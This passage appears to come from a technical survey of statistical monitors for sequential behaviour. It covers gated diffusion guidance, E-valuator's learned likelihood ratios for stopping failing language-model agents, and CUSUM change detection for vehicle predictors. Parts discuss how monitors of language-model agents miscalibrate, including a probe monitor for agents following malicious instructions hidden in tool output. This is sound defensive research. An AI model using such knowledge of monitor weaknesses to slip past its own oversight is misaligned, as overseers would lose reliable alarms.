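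The feedback is strongest late in the chain. With the paper's noise schedule, the same difference between the two noise predictions counts about 95 times as much in the second-to-last denoising step as in the first. This agrees with the paper's plots, in which ℓ stays near zero during the early steps and passes τ late or never. If the gate opens late, few steps remain, but each can change ℓ a great deal.

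*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits how much more often a policy can choose an action than a safe policy does. For each action, it clips the ratio of an optimised policy's probability to the safe policy's at a calibrated bound, then renormalises the result. LRT-Diffusion does not bound this ratio, and with β_max = 1 the good head can almost entirely determine later steps.

### Chains that open the gate and fall back

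The gate checks ℓ before every step, but calibration records only its final value. If ℓ rises above τ at step 30 and falls back below it by step 50, the gate has steered part of the chain, but calibration does not count this as an activation.

The gripper example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the two means differ by 0.283σ at every denoising step. With the gate closed, ℓ then has the same distribution as for the gripper's background readings, with mean −2 and variance 4 after 50 steps. Suppose also that the gate is hard, with β_max = 1, and that ℓ can be treated as a continuous curve.

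Until ℓ first reaches τ, the gate is closed and the chain is an ordinary background chain. The probability that the gate ever opens is therefore the probability that the running maximum of an unsteered chain reaches τ. From that moment, ℓ drifts up when it is above τ and down equally fast when it is below, so it is as likely to finish on one side as on the other:

P(final ℓ ≥ τ) = ½ P(gate ever opens).

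A threshold that leaves 5% of final values above it, 1.92 in this example, thus lets the gate open in 10% of chains. With 50 separate steps, the ratio of these percentages is somewhat below two, because ℓ usually lands a little above τ when it crosses and is then more likely to stay there.

For a hard gate, the running maximum of unsteered chains would give a better threshold. This threshold controls how often the gate opens at all, and calibrating it takes a single pass because the gate has no effect before the first crossing. In the example, the threshold is 2.43, the same value found earlier for the gripper.

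A soft gate opens gradually, with no clear threshold. With β_max = 1, δ = 2 and τ = 1.92, β is 0.28 at the start of the chain, when ℓ is zero. Every action therefore receives some steering, including actions counted as inactive in calibration.

### A threshold that changes its own distribution

The guarantee for the quantile assumes a fixed sampler, but the threshold τ is part of the sampler. If the sixth pass changes the threshold, its chains were simulated with the fifth pass's threshold in the gate, while the deployed policy uses the sixth's. The guarantee then doesn't cover the deployed policy unless the two thresholds are nearly equal. Sun attributes the guarantee to "a single calibration pass", which would be correct if the gate were fixed beforehand.

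*Dynamic Negative Guidance* describes a similar circularity within a single chain, where the guidance strength depends on the posterior and the posterior depends on where the guidance has moved the sample. It resolves this by using the previous step's value. LRT-Diffusion does the same within a chain, since β depends only on the evidence from earlier steps. The circularity between passes remains, and the loop can resolve it only by reaching a threshold that another pass would leave unchanged.

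Repeated calibration passes may not converge. In the example with the hard gate and α = 0.05, the first pass uses only unsteered chains and gives τ = 1.29. With the gate set at that threshold, many chains cross it and the feedback pushes them higher, so the second pass gives 3.32. The gate then rarely opens, and the third pass gives 1.30. If each pass moves τ all the way to the new quantile, τ keeps alternating between about 1.3 and 3.3 and never settles at 1.92. Stopping after an odd number of passes leaves about 11% of final values above the threshold, and stopping after an even number leaves 0.7%.

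The soft gate with δ = 1 behaves a little better. Six undamped passes give τ values of 1.3, 3.5, 1.6, 3.2, 1.8 and 3.0, which slowly approach 2.4. Stopping after the sixth pass leaves about 2% of final values above τ instead of 5%. The loop therefore needs momentum, and "light" momentum may not be enough. In the hard-gate example, the loop settles only if each pass moves τ less than about halfway to the new quantile.

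Some of the paper's published thresholds appear to come from a calibration loop that had not converged. For a simulated one-legged robot, calibration gave τ = 5.58 at α = 0.10, 6.71 at α = 0.05 and 9.87 at α = 0.01. For unsteered chains, the universal bound limits these thresholds to log(1/α), or 2.30, 3.00 and 4.61, so steering must have affected the simulations.

The same limits apply to a settled threshold with a hard gate. The chain is unsteered until its first crossing, and by Ville's inequality the probability of that crossing is at most e^(−τ). A soft gate steers earlier, but this doesn't seem enough to explain the difference. With β_max = 1 and δ = 2, a continuous ℓ would reach 5.58 in only about 2% of chains, far below the calibration target of 10%. Unless the settings for this robot differed from the defaults, the last pass most likely ended on the high side of an oscillation.

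A simple check is to simulate one more batch with the final threshold in the gate and measure the fraction of chains that end above it. With 5,000 chains and a rate near 5%, the standard error of this fraction is about 0.3 percentage points. A much larger gap between the measured and target rates would show that the loop needs more passes or stronger damping.

### Why Neyman–Pearson optimality does not cover the gated sampler

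The Neyman–Pearson argument requires two fixed distributions and a single decision after the last step. An unsteered chain from one of the two heads meets both conditions, so rejecting the background when the final ℓ exceeds τ is the most powerful test at its Type-I error rate. The paper proves this for what it calls the hard gate, but the proof covers only the final decision, not a gate that acts during the chain.

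A gated chain comes from neither distribution. It starts at or near the background head and may later move towards the good head, depending on its own earlier noise. Its distribution also changes with τ. Sharpening the soft gate doesn't help, because the sampler then approaches the hard-gated one, which also influences its own data.

Power has no clear meaning for the deployed policy, because no chain comes from Q independently of the gate. With a hard gate, every chain follows the background head until ℓ first reaches τ, so every opening is a false activation by the test's definition. The gate opens because random draws from the background head happened to be more likely under the good head.

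Calibration and deployment run the same sampling steps and differ only in where the states come from. If the loop settles and the states match, a fraction α of the policy's actions will end with ℓ above τ. α therefore sets how often the policy departs strongly from the background, rather than how often it misclassifies a background chain as a good one.

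## E-valuator: learned likelihood ratios for language-model agents

LRT-Diffusion computes both densities from the sampler's formula. A language-model agent that searches for documents, calls tools and then writes an answer has no such formula, so *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) estimates the likelihood ratio from labelled examples.

An agent works on a user's prompt, and after each action a second model, the verifier, scores the work so far, usually between 0 and 1. The verifier can be a language model that gives a probability of success or a process reward model, which is trained to judge individual reasoning steps. The agent's final answer is either correct or incorrect. The trajectory under test is the sequence of scores, so the operator doesn't need access to the internals of the agent or the verifier.

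The background P is the distribution of score sequences from trajectories that end in a correct answer, and the alternative Q is the distribution from those that end in an incorrect one. The test therefore detects likely failure rather than novelty. A trajectory is classified by whether its final answer is correct, regardless of how unusual its method is or how common its mistake. Novelty affects the test only if it changes the scores, so the test will probably miss a new kind of failure that the verifier rates highly. A false alarm stops an agent that would have got the answer right.

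### From a classifier to a likelihood ratio

Estimating p and q separately would require a model of whole score sequences, with all their dependence from step to step. A classifier that predicts success from the scores so far avoids this, because Bayes' rule gives

q(s₁, …, sₜ) / p(s₁, …, sₜ) = [Pr(failure | s₁, …, sₜ) / Pr(success | s₁, …, sₜ)] × [Pr(success) / Pr(failure)].

Suppose 60% of an agent's trajectories succeed, and after the third score the classifier estimates the probability of success at 0.2. The odds of failure are then 0.8/0.2 = 4. Multiplying them by the prior odds of success, 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, gives a likelihood ratio of 6. With α = 0.10, the threshold is 1/α = 10, so the agent continues. If the fourth score lowers the probability of success to 0.1, the ratio rises to 9 × 1.5 = 13.5, which exceeds the threshold and triggers the alarm.

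The second factor removes the effect of the base rate. With the same threshold of 10, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time triggers the alarm when its probability of success falls to 0.13, while an agent that succeeds 90% of the time triggers it at 0.47.

Comparing the probability of success with α directly ignores this factor, and Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which this causes far too many false alarms. A verifier gives a score of 0.005 in 99% of cases and 0.5 in the rest, and both scores are perfectly calibrated, meaning that they equal the actual frequency of success. An operator who wants a false-alarm rate of 1% rejects every trajectory that scores below 0.01. But successes are so rare that about half of them have the low score, so the false-alarm rate is about 50%. The likelihood ratio for the low score is only 2, far below the 100 that α = 0.01 requires.

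E-valuator trains a separate classifier for each step, normally a logistic regression on all the scores up to that step. The classifier's output gives the cumulative ratio directly, without a sum over increments. Because logistic regression makes the log-odds linear in its inputs, the estimated ℓ is a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant. This form is exact for the gripper example, where both distributions were normal with equal variances, but only approximate for most verifiers.

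The classifier for step t learns only from trajectories with at least t steps, while the base rate comes from all trajectories. The ratio therefore also reflects the fact that the agent is still working at step t. If half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes last at least eight steps, reaching step 8 by itself multiplies the ratio by five.

### Why the 1/α threshold no longer holds

With a threshold of 1/α, Ville's inequality keeps the false-alarm rate of the exact likelihood ratio at or below α. This ratio also has the highest expected logarithm under Q, no matter when the test stops, among all statistics to which the inequality applies. Neither result is guaranteed to hold when the ratio is estimated.

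When p is known, a poor choice of q only reduces power. But when a classifier estimates the ratio directly, the estimate may not have mean 1 under the background. The classifiers for successive steps may also be inconsistent with one another, so the step from Λₜ₋₁ to Λₜ in the proof can fail as well.

Suppose overconfident classifiers double every value of ℓ in the gripper example. The doubled value reaches the threshold of log 20 = 3.00 when the true ℓ reaches 1.50, which happens in about 17% of background episodes if we treat ℓ as a continuous curve. The exact ratio reached the threshold in 2.2% of them, and the operator asked for 5%. Underconfident classifiers shrink ℓ instead, which reduces power. The default logistic regression that Sadhuka and colleagues use penalises large weights, which tends to pull the ratios towards 1 and make this safer error more likely.

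Short trajectories can hide errors in the estimated ratios. On medical exam questions, where trajectories averaged 2.4 steps, the 1/α threshold gave a false-alarm rate of only 0.045 at α = 0.5, so even a large estimation error would not have pushed the rate above α. The first version of the paper tested chess games, which often ran to more than 50 moves. A chess engine scored the position after each move, and the null hypothesis was that White would win. At low α, the 1/α threshold gave a false-alarm rate above α, which the paper attributes to errors in the estimated ratios.

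### A threshold from sorted maxima

E-valuator therefore treats the estimated ratio as a score of unknown quality and measures how high it rises in successful trajectories. It splits the labelled trajectories into two halves, trains the classifiers on one half, and then freezes them. For each successful trajectory in the other half, it records the highest estimated ratio. The halves must be separate because classifiers tend to overfit their training examples. They would give successful training trajectories unusually low ratios, making the threshold too low.

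Let u be the level that the running maximum exceeds in a fraction α of all successful trajectories. Any threshold at or above u is safe. Nobody knows u, but each of the n recorded maxima falls below it with probability 1 − α, independently of the others, so the number that do so has a binomial distribution. The k-th smallest maximum lies below u exactly when at least k of the maxima do. E-valuator takes the smallest k for which

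Pr(Bin(n, 1 − α) ≥ k) ≤ δ

and uses the k-th smallest maximum as its threshold. Here δ is the chance that the calibration fails, in the sense that an unlucky sample produces a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above α. The paper calls the result a probably approximately correct (PAC) threshold.

The highest threshold the sample can offer is its largest maximum, k = n. This lies below u only if all n maxima do, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Setting that to at most δ gives the minimum sample,

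n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For α = δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 58.4, so calibration needs 59 successful trajectories. With the same δ, it needs 29 for α = 0.10 and 299 for α = 0.01. With fewer than the required number, the method has no finite threshold and the monitor can never raise an alarm.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies the same rule to monitors that read a language model's internal activations. One of its four cases had only 23 independent calibration units, so the monitor raised no alarms on the test data. Gao does not count the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as a success.

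The 59 trajectories must all be successful and come from the threshold half. If the agent succeeds 25% of the time, getting them takes about 472 labelled trajectories in total. If it succeeds 90% of the time, about 131 are enough, but the other half then contains only six or seven failures, which is very few examples for learning what failure looks like.

### How precise the threshold is

LRT-Diffusion uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality for its guarantee. With 59 trajectories, the DKW margin at 95% confidence is 0.177, so even with the threshold at the largest recorded maximum, the inequality guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 17.7%, whereas the binomial calculation guarantees 5%. Guaranteeing 5% with DKW takes 738 successful trajectories.

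The table sets α and δ to 0.05. The ranks and bounds for calibration sets of 69, 100 and 372 trajectories come from Gao. If the threshold is the r-th largest of n maxima and there are no ties, the false-alarm rate averages r/(n+1) over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn.

| Successful trajectories | Rank of the threshold, counted from the largest | Guaranteed false-alarm rate | Average false-alarm rate | DKW margin |
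|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1 | 4.95% | 1.7% | 17.7% |
| 69 | 1 | 4.25% | 1.4% | 16.3% |
| 100 | 2 | 4.66% | 2.0% | 13.6% |
| 372 | 12 | 4.85% | 3.2% | 7.0% |

At the minimum sample size, the guarantee makes the test conservative. An operator who allows 5% false alarms gets 1.7% on average, and the test loses power as a result. The false-alarm rate approaches 5% slowly as data is added, and with 372 trajectories it still averages only 3.2%.

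In large samples both margins shrink in proportion to 1/√n, but the binomial one also depends on α. At α = 0.05 it is about a quarter of the DKW margin, so DKW needs roughly 14 times as many trajectories for the same precision. At α = 0.5 DKW needs less than three times as many. A loose bound matters little when a computer can simulate another thousand denoising chains, but each further agent trajectory requires another run and another answer to check.

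A weaker guarantee allows a lower threshold. The ranking rule of Ding and colleagues controls the false-alarm rate only on average over calibration sets. With 59 maxima, it would set the threshold at the third-largest, for an average rate of 5%. But about 43% of calibration sets would give a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 5%. E-valuator's rule limits that proportion to δ.

### What the guarantee assumes

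Ties can break the guarantee. A language model asked for a probability often answers in round numbers, so many trajectories can share the same maximum. E-valuator raises the alarm when the ratio equals or exceeds the threshold, and with enough ties this rejects more than a fraction α of successful trajectories. Gao's rule rejects only when the ratio exceeds the threshold, so ties make the test more cautious.

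The binomial calculation also needs independent trajectories. Gao points out that exchangeability, the weaker condition that the order of the data carries no information, is not enough for this kind of guarantee. Twenty tasks with five attempts each are not 100 independent trajectories, because a task that confuses the agent will probably produce similar scores each time. Gao therefore groups all attempts at a task and records one maximum per group.

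Finally, the successful trajectories seen in deployment must have the same distribution as those in the calibration set. A change in the proportion of successes does not by itself affect the false-alarm rate, which is defined only over successful trajectories. But harder tasks are likely to change the scores of successful trajectories as well as their proportion. Raising the limit on the number of steps can also invalidate the threshold, as it did in the gripper example.

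One of Gao's tests shows how large such an error can be. He monitored an agent for signs that it would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Calibration on 100 independent units certified a false-alarm rate of at most 8.9%, for a target of 10%. On the test data the rate was 18.7%, or 14 false alarms in 75 units. If the calibration and test data had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.0017, so Gao concludes that the two distributions differed.

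### Results on six datasets

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator with three agents on six datasets:

- Aviary, an agent that calls tools, worked on school mathematics (GSM8k) and on questions that require several searches (HotpotQA).
- OctoTools, another tool-calling agent, answered medical exam questions (MedQA).
- Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned step by step through competition mathematics (MATH and AIME) and general exam questions (MMLU-Pro).

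Claude Haiku 3.5 scored the two tool-calling agents, and a process reward model scored Claude Sonnet 4. None of the verifiers was strong, with AUROCs averaged over steps ranging from 0.59 to 0.70. Each experiment used 20% of the data for calibration and the rest for testing, and the paper averages results over 50 random splits.

The paper's first version, from December 2025, compared E-valuator with a verifier whose scores were recalibrated to match the observed frequency of success. On HotpotQA at α = 0.5, rejecting whenever the recalibrated score fell below α gave a false-alarm rate of 0.61 and a power of 0.84. E-valuator with the PAC threshold had a lower false-alarm rate, 0.48, and nearly the same power, 0.81. With the 1/α threshold, its false-alarm rate was 0.21 and its power was 0.62.

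A May 2026 revision added two stronger competing methods. The first, the PAC verifier, calibrates a threshold on the raw verifier score. The second is a randomised form of Ville's test, which keeps the threshold of 1/α during the trajectory but adds a final check against Z/α, where Z is a random number between 0 and 1. If the final ratio is 5 and α is 0.05, this check rejects with probability 0.25. The final check uses the part of α that trajectories below the 1/α threshold would otherwise leave unused, but an alarm after the last step cannot save any work.

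The results for HotpotQA at α = 0.4 were:

| Method | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator, PAC threshold | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Randomised Ville | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| PAC verifier (calibrated raw score) | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Randomised Ville slightly exceeds its target here, and it also failed to control false alarms on MMLU-Pro and AIME. This is expected with estimated ratios, because the randomised check leaves less slack than the ordinary 1/α threshold to absorb errors in the ratio.

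The comparison with the PAC verifier overstates E-valuator's advantage because the two methods' powers were measured at very different false-alarm rates. Both methods were allowed a rate of 0.40, but the PAC verifier's actual rate was only 0.12. Round-number scores may be the cause. If many trajectories share the lowest score, the threshold has to include all of them or none. Combining several scores into a ratio produces more distinct values, so the threshold can be set to bring the false-alarm rate closer to the target. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the ratio separates success from failure better at equal false-alarm rates.

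An α of 0.4 is also far higher than most operators would accept, since it lets the monitor stop up to four in ten of the agent's successful attempts. It makes more sense where stopping an attempt early does little harm. In the December version, the researchers ended every MATH trajectory at its first alarm. The agent then solved 50% of the problems instead of 58%, using 81% of the tokens it would have used without stopping. Stopping by the raw or recalibrated score took more than 95% of the tokens to reach the same accuracy.

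Many of the rejections on MATH came right after the first action, so a large part of the gain there depended little on accumulating evidence. On MMLU-Pro, more rejections came later in the trajectory.

On MATH, replacing logistic regression with a support vector machine, another standard classifier, made little difference. The size of the calibration set also mattered little until it shrank to 2% of the data, or 100 labelled trajectories. At that size the results varied more, and the test became conservative for small α. It became conservative because setting the threshold requires a minimum number of successful trajectories. Half of the 100 trajectories are used to set the threshold, and about 58% of those are successful, which leaves about 29. At δ = 0.05, that is just enough for α = 0.10 and too few for any smaller α.

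### Is the ratio worth learning?

A monitor could skip the classifiers and raise the alarm as soon as the verifier's score drops below a fixed level. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues compared this simpler design with E-valuator, using both E-valuator's 1/α and PAC thresholds, in the workshop paper *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (July 2026). They calibrated the fixed level with either conformal risk control (CRC) or an upper confidence bound (UCB). CRC keeps the false-alarm rate, averaged over calibration sets, within the target, and for false alarms it amounts to the ranking rule of Ding and colleagues. UCB gives the same kind of guarantee as E-valuator's PAC threshold.

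All four monitors received the same scores and the same calibration set. The simple monitors can use the whole set to choose the threshold, while E-valuator's PAC version must use part of it to fit the classifiers. UCB has a different disadvantage, because it relies on a general bound for losses between 0 and 1. When each trajectory either raises a false alarm or doesn't, that bound is never tighter than the exact binomial calculation.

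The experiments on mathematical reasoning used the MATH dataset, on which Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B-Instruct solved 26%. A Qwen process reward model scored each step. Two other datasets concerned harmful output. In Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, people tried to provoke harmful replies over several turns, and the safety classifier Llama Guard scored the conversation after each turn. FineHarm consists of single replies, which a small model trained for the purpose scored token by token.

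False alarms stayed within the target except when E-valuator used the 1/α threshold on Mistral's solutions, where they exceeded targets of 0.05 and 0.10. With that threshold, E-valuator had the highest power of the four at small targets, but part of that power came from the excess false alarms. The PAC threshold kept false alarms within the target in the same experiment, as expected from the argument about estimation error.

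No design consistently had the most power. On MATH, E-valuator's PAC version and UCB were about equal, and CRC, which has a weaker guarantee, had more power than UCB. E-valuator's PAC version did best on the red-teaming conversations, while CRC and UCB did best on FineHarm.

The clearest difference was that the simple thresholds raised their correct alarms earlier than E-valuator on all the datasets, on MATH after about half of the solution. This contradicts the May 2026 results of Sadhuka and colleagues, who found that E-valuator detected failures sooner than the PAC verifier on every dataset they report except AIME. On HotpotQA at α = 0.4, E-valuator took 3.2 steps on average to detect a failure, and the PAC verifier took 4.3.

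Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the two papers measure delay. Schirmer and colleagues average only over the failures that a monitor catches, so catching difficult failures late raises a monitor's average delay. Suppose one monitor catches 60 of 100 failures halfway through, and a second catches the same 60 at the same point and another 20 when 90% of the trajectory is over. The second is better, but its average delay is 60% instead of 50%. The HotpotQA figures suggest that the other paper includes missed failures in the average and counts them at full trajectory length. The PAC verifier misses most failures there, and its average of 4.3 steps is close to the mean trajectory length of 4.7. Under that convention, catching more failures before the trajectory ends lowers the average delay.

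The choice of measure can't fully explain these results, because on FineHarm the simple thresholds had both the highest power and the shortest delay. This is probably because a single low score can trigger them, whereas E-valuator's classifier weighs that score against all the earlier ones. One wrong step can ruin a mathematical solution, and one harmful passage makes a reply harmful, so when a verifier reliably recognises these errors, the earlier scores add little information. Combining several scores is more likely to help with the weaker verifiers in the E-valuator experiments. A fixed threshold also ignores any tendency of the scores to change with the step number. Schirmer and colleagues name this as a limitation of their design, and separate classifiers can correct it.

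They consider it an advantage that their method can limit missed detections instead of false alarms, since E-valuator guarantees only the false-alarm rate. That restriction comes from E-valuator's published procedure, and the same ratio could be used to limit missed detections. The same binomial argument would bound the missed-detection rate if the threshold were a sufficiently low value among the sorted maxima of the unsuccessful calibration trajectories.

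Score quality mattered more than the choice of monitor. For Mistral's solutions, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the process reward model with the lowest log-probability that Mistral assigned to any token in the step, which takes almost no computation to obtain. At a target of about 0.3, power fell from above 0.9 to around 0.5, and all four monitors lost a substantial amount of power.

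## Change detection: when the departure begins partway through

In the tests so far, the alternative hypothesis is that a trajectory is abnormal from its first step. But a robot's grasp may hold for 30 steps and then begin to slip. The cumulative log-likelihood ratio ℓ reacts slowly to such a change because it falls during the normal steps and must recover from that drop before it can reach the rejection threshold.

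### What the normal steps cost

Suppose the slip in the gripper example is harder and raises the mean reading from 0 to 1 instead of to 0.283. Each reading x then adds x − 0.5 to ℓ, which averages −0.5 while the grasp holds and +0.5 once it slips. If the slip starts at step 1, ℓ reaches Ville's threshold of 3.00 after about seven steps. If it starts after step 30, ℓ has fallen to about −15 by then, and the last 20 steps of the episode raise it only to about −5. Because of random variation, ℓ still crosses the threshold in roughly one such episode in seven.

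In 1954 Ewan Page proposed a sum that cannot fall below zero, now known as CUSUM (for cumulative sum):

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log [q(xₜ) / p(xₜ)]), with S₀ = 0.

The test raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches the threshold τ. The table shows both sums for ten invented readings, with the slip starting at step 6.

| Step | Reading | Step term | ℓ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | −1.7 | 0 |
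| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −4.1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | −3.2 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −3.0 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | −1.6 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.9 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 3.5 |

With a threshold of 3.00, CUSUM raises the alarm at step 9, the fourth step of the slip. At step 10, ℓ is still −0.6 and would take about seven more steps to trigger an alarm.

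S always equals ℓ minus the lowest value ℓ has reached so far. At step 9, S is −0.9 − (−4.1) = 3.2. S is also the highest log-likelihood ratio over all possible starting points for the change, so the operator doesn't need to know when the change began.

### From a mean time to a probability per episode

Choosing the starting point freely also gives random fluctuations more chances to cause an alarm, so the two sums need different thresholds. Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm for ℓ, but S has a new chance to cross its threshold after every reset, so a false alarm is practically certain if monitoring continues long enough.

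CUSUM's usual guarantee therefore concerns the mean time to a false alarm, the average number of steps before an alarm when no change occurs. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, give the standard result for independent observations with known distributions. A threshold of τ makes the mean time at least e^τ, and no other rule with the same mean time has a shorter worst-case average detection delay. They write α for one divided by the mean time, a frequency per step. A threshold of log 20 = 3.00 guarantees at most one false alarm per 20 steps on average, whereas the same threshold for ℓ guarantees a false alarm in at most 5% of episodes.

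To convert a mean time M into a probability for an episode of n steps, we can treat false alarms as equally likely at every step. The waiting time is then approximately exponential, and

P(false alarm within n steps) ≈ 1 − e^(−n/M).

For α = 0.05 per episode, M must be about 19.5 times the episode length, or 975 steps for the gripper.

The threshold τ can also be set from a target false-alarm probability α without approximation. CUSUM can raise an alarm only if a likelihood ratio started afresh at some step reaches e^τ. By Ville's inequality, the probability of this under the background is at most e^(−τ) for each starting step, and an episode has n possible starting steps. The false-alarm probability is therefore at most n·e^(−τ), and setting τ = log(n/α) keeps it at or below α. This threshold is log n higher than Ville's threshold for ℓ because the start of the change is unknown. The argument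 also covers dependent steps, provided that p is the correct conditional density at each one.

The table applies these rules to the harder slip and a 50-step episode. The false-alarm rates and delays come from continuous-curve approximations with Siegmund's correction, and the delays are calculated for a slip that begins when S is at zero.

| Rule for the threshold | τ | Mean time to false alarm | False alarms per episode | Mean delay |
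|---|---|---|---|---|
| log 20 | 3.00 | 118 steps | 33% | 6 steps |
| Exponential conversion | 5.04 | 975 steps | 4.4% | 10 steps |
| log(n/α) | 6.91 | 6,400 steps | 0.6% | 14 steps |

With the exponential conversion, CUSUM catches about 95% of the slips that begin after step 30. Its false-alarm rate is 4.4%, slightly below the 5% target, because the statistic S starts at zero and cannot reach the threshold in the first few steps.

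This start-up time matters more when evidence accumulates slowly. For the original slip, with a mean of 0.283, a mean time of 975 steps corresponds to a threshold of about 3.45. Only about 2% of 50-step background episodes reach that threshold, rather than the 5% given by the exponential conversion, because S takes a large part of the episode to climb that far. The conversion is therefore reliable only if the episode is much longer than a typical climb. For shorter episodes, an operator can calibrate on the maximum of S in each background episode, as E-valuator does with its estimated ratio.

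### Monitoring the errors of a vehicle predictor

Guo and colleagues use CUSUM to warn a self-driving car that it has entered a situation its predictor handles badly. The predictor is a neural network that forecasts the paths of nearby vehicles. The trajectory tested is the sequence of the predictor's errors, usually the average distance between the forecast and actual positions. A new kind of junction will therefore not raise an alarm if the predictor handles it well. The test doesn't use the action probabilities of any driving policy.

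The researchers tested two predictors, GRIP++ and FQA, on recorded traffic from cities (ApolloScape and nuScenes) and highways (NGSIM). To create a change at a known time, they altered one frame of a neighbouring vehicle's recorded path. They chose each alteration to mislead the predictor but kept it physically plausible. The average error rose by 35% to 165%, depending on the predictor and dataset.

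The errors before and after the change each fit a mixture of two normal distributions. The researchers varied how much of this the test could use:

- With full knowledge, p and q are the two fitted mixtures.
- With partial knowledge of the change, p is still the mixture, but q is a single normal distribution with the correct mean and variance.
- With partial knowledge of both, p and q are both single normal distributions.
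- With no knowledge of the change, q is the background mixture shifted upwards by a chosen amount κ.

These tests work only if the average step term is negative before the change and positive after it. The average after the change is the true distribution's Kullback–Leibler divergence from p minus its divergence from q. For FQA on ApolloScape, this is 0.203 − 0.041 = 0.162, so the single normal distribution is close enough. Replacing p is riskier because it raises the average before the change to 0.358 − 0.404 = −0.046 in the same experiment, barely below zero. An error in p also removes the guarantee that the mean time to a false alarm is at least e^τ.

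These numbers are uncertain because a second table in the paper gives much larger values for what should be the same quantities. With full knowledge, the average step after the change should equal the divergence of 0.203, but the second table gives 1.01.

With a true shift of 2.5, the test without knowledge of the change succeeded with κ = 1 but failed with κ = 5 and κ = 10. This is because, for a normal background and a true shift of η, the average step after the change has the same sign as η − κ/2, which is positive for κ = 1, zero for κ = 5 and negative for κ = 10. An operator should therefore set κ to the smallest shift worth detecting.

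The researchers compared delays at equal mean times to false alarm, with 10,000 trials per method. The change came at step 0, when S is zero and CUSUM has the furthest to climb. For GRIP++ on ApolloScape, the delays were:

| Method | Delay in steps |
|---|---|
| CUSUM, full knowledge | 3 |
| CUSUM, partial knowledge of the change | 5 |
| CUSUM, partial knowledge of both | 8 |
| Z-score over a moving window | 15 |
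| Chi-square over a moving window | 50 |

The paper's claim of 95% faster detection matches the comparison with the chi-square test. Against the Z-score, the reduction is 80%.

In one illustrated run with a threshold of 7, the alarm came 14 steps after a change at step 490. That threshold guarantees a mean time of at least 1,097 steps before a false alarm. If the mean were exactly 1,097, about 36% of normal stretches of 490 steps would contain a false alarm. Overshoot probably makes the real rate much lower, but that doesn't follow from the guarantee.

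On the road, the error of a forecast is known only after the other vehicle has driven the predicted stretch, which is 6 frames long on ApolloScape and 25 on NGSIM. The reported delays are measured from the first changed error, so this wait would add to them. Consecutive forecasts also cover mostly the same stretch of road, which makes their errors strongly dependent. A test that treats them as independent counts much of the same evidence several times.

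### When normal errors have two levels

Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, address one source of this dependence. Normal errors tend to stay low for a while and then stay high, for example when traffic becomes dense. The high-error component of the mixture accounts for 6% of errors for GRIP++ on the NGSIM highways and 42% for FQA on ApolloScape. A test that uses the overall mixture as its background can raise a false alarm during a long spell of high but normal errors.

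Their method assigns each error to the component that most probably produced it and uses that component as the background for the step. It keeps a separate sum and an adjustable threshold for each component. The researchers compared it with ordinary CUSUM in 5,000 simulated runs of 3,000 steps, with different patterns of switching between low and high errors.

| Switching pattern | Delay, ordinary CUSUM | Delay, two components |
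|---|---|---|
| No switching | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Independent at every step | 13.8 | 12.9 |
| Markov (depends on the current level) | 18.7 | 11.2 |
| Arbitrary | 17.2 | 12.0 |

The gain is largest when spells are long, as we would expect if the overall mixture is the wrong conditional distribution within a spell. For independent switching, the paper reports an improvement of 14.6%, but the delays it reports give 6.5%.

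The two-component method's detection delay rose from 8.2 steps to 9.1 when it had only partial knowledge of the change, and to 12.4 when it had none. The reported false-alarm rate stayed between 0.034 and 0.036. The paper defines this rate as one divided by the mean time to a false alarm, which implies a false alarm every 28 or 29 steps on average. But in the switching experiments, the method's mean times to a false alarm were over 2,000 steps. The reported rate must measure something else or come from a different calibration, and the paper doesn't explain which.

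Even 2,000 steps is short compared with the runs. In the Markov case the mean time to a false alarm was about 2,240 steps, so if false-alarm times are exponentially distributed, about 74% of normal 3,000-step runs would contain one. The standard bound doesn't automatically apply here either, because each error is used both to select the background and as evidence against it. Guo and Su refer to a companion paper for formal guarantees.

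### Injected faults in reinforcement learning

For deployed policies, the change may be a failing sensor or motor. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) built *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark that introduces such faults at a known step. Their demonstration uses one trained policy for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with four possible engine commands. Episodes last up to 500 steps, and the fault begins at step 166.

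The benchmark introduces five of its nine faults by editing the recorded observations after a normal run. These edits add noise, set readings to zero, shuffle readings over time, shift all readings or replace them with older ones. The policy never reacts to the edited readings, although it would react to a faulty sensor on a real spacecraft. The other four faults act during the run, because they change which states the spacecraft reaches. One repeats an old engine command, and the others scale the spacecraft's movements constantly, gradually or only when the main engine fires. When an old command is repeated, the log still contains the one the policy gave, so a detector must infer the fault from the movement.

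The researchers trained eight detectors on 30 clean episodes and tested each on 20 faulty episodes per fault. Most detectors used a high percentile of the scores on clean data as the alarm threshold. PEDM, which compares the observed next state with samples from an ensemble of learned dynamics models, used the highest score from held-out clean transitions.

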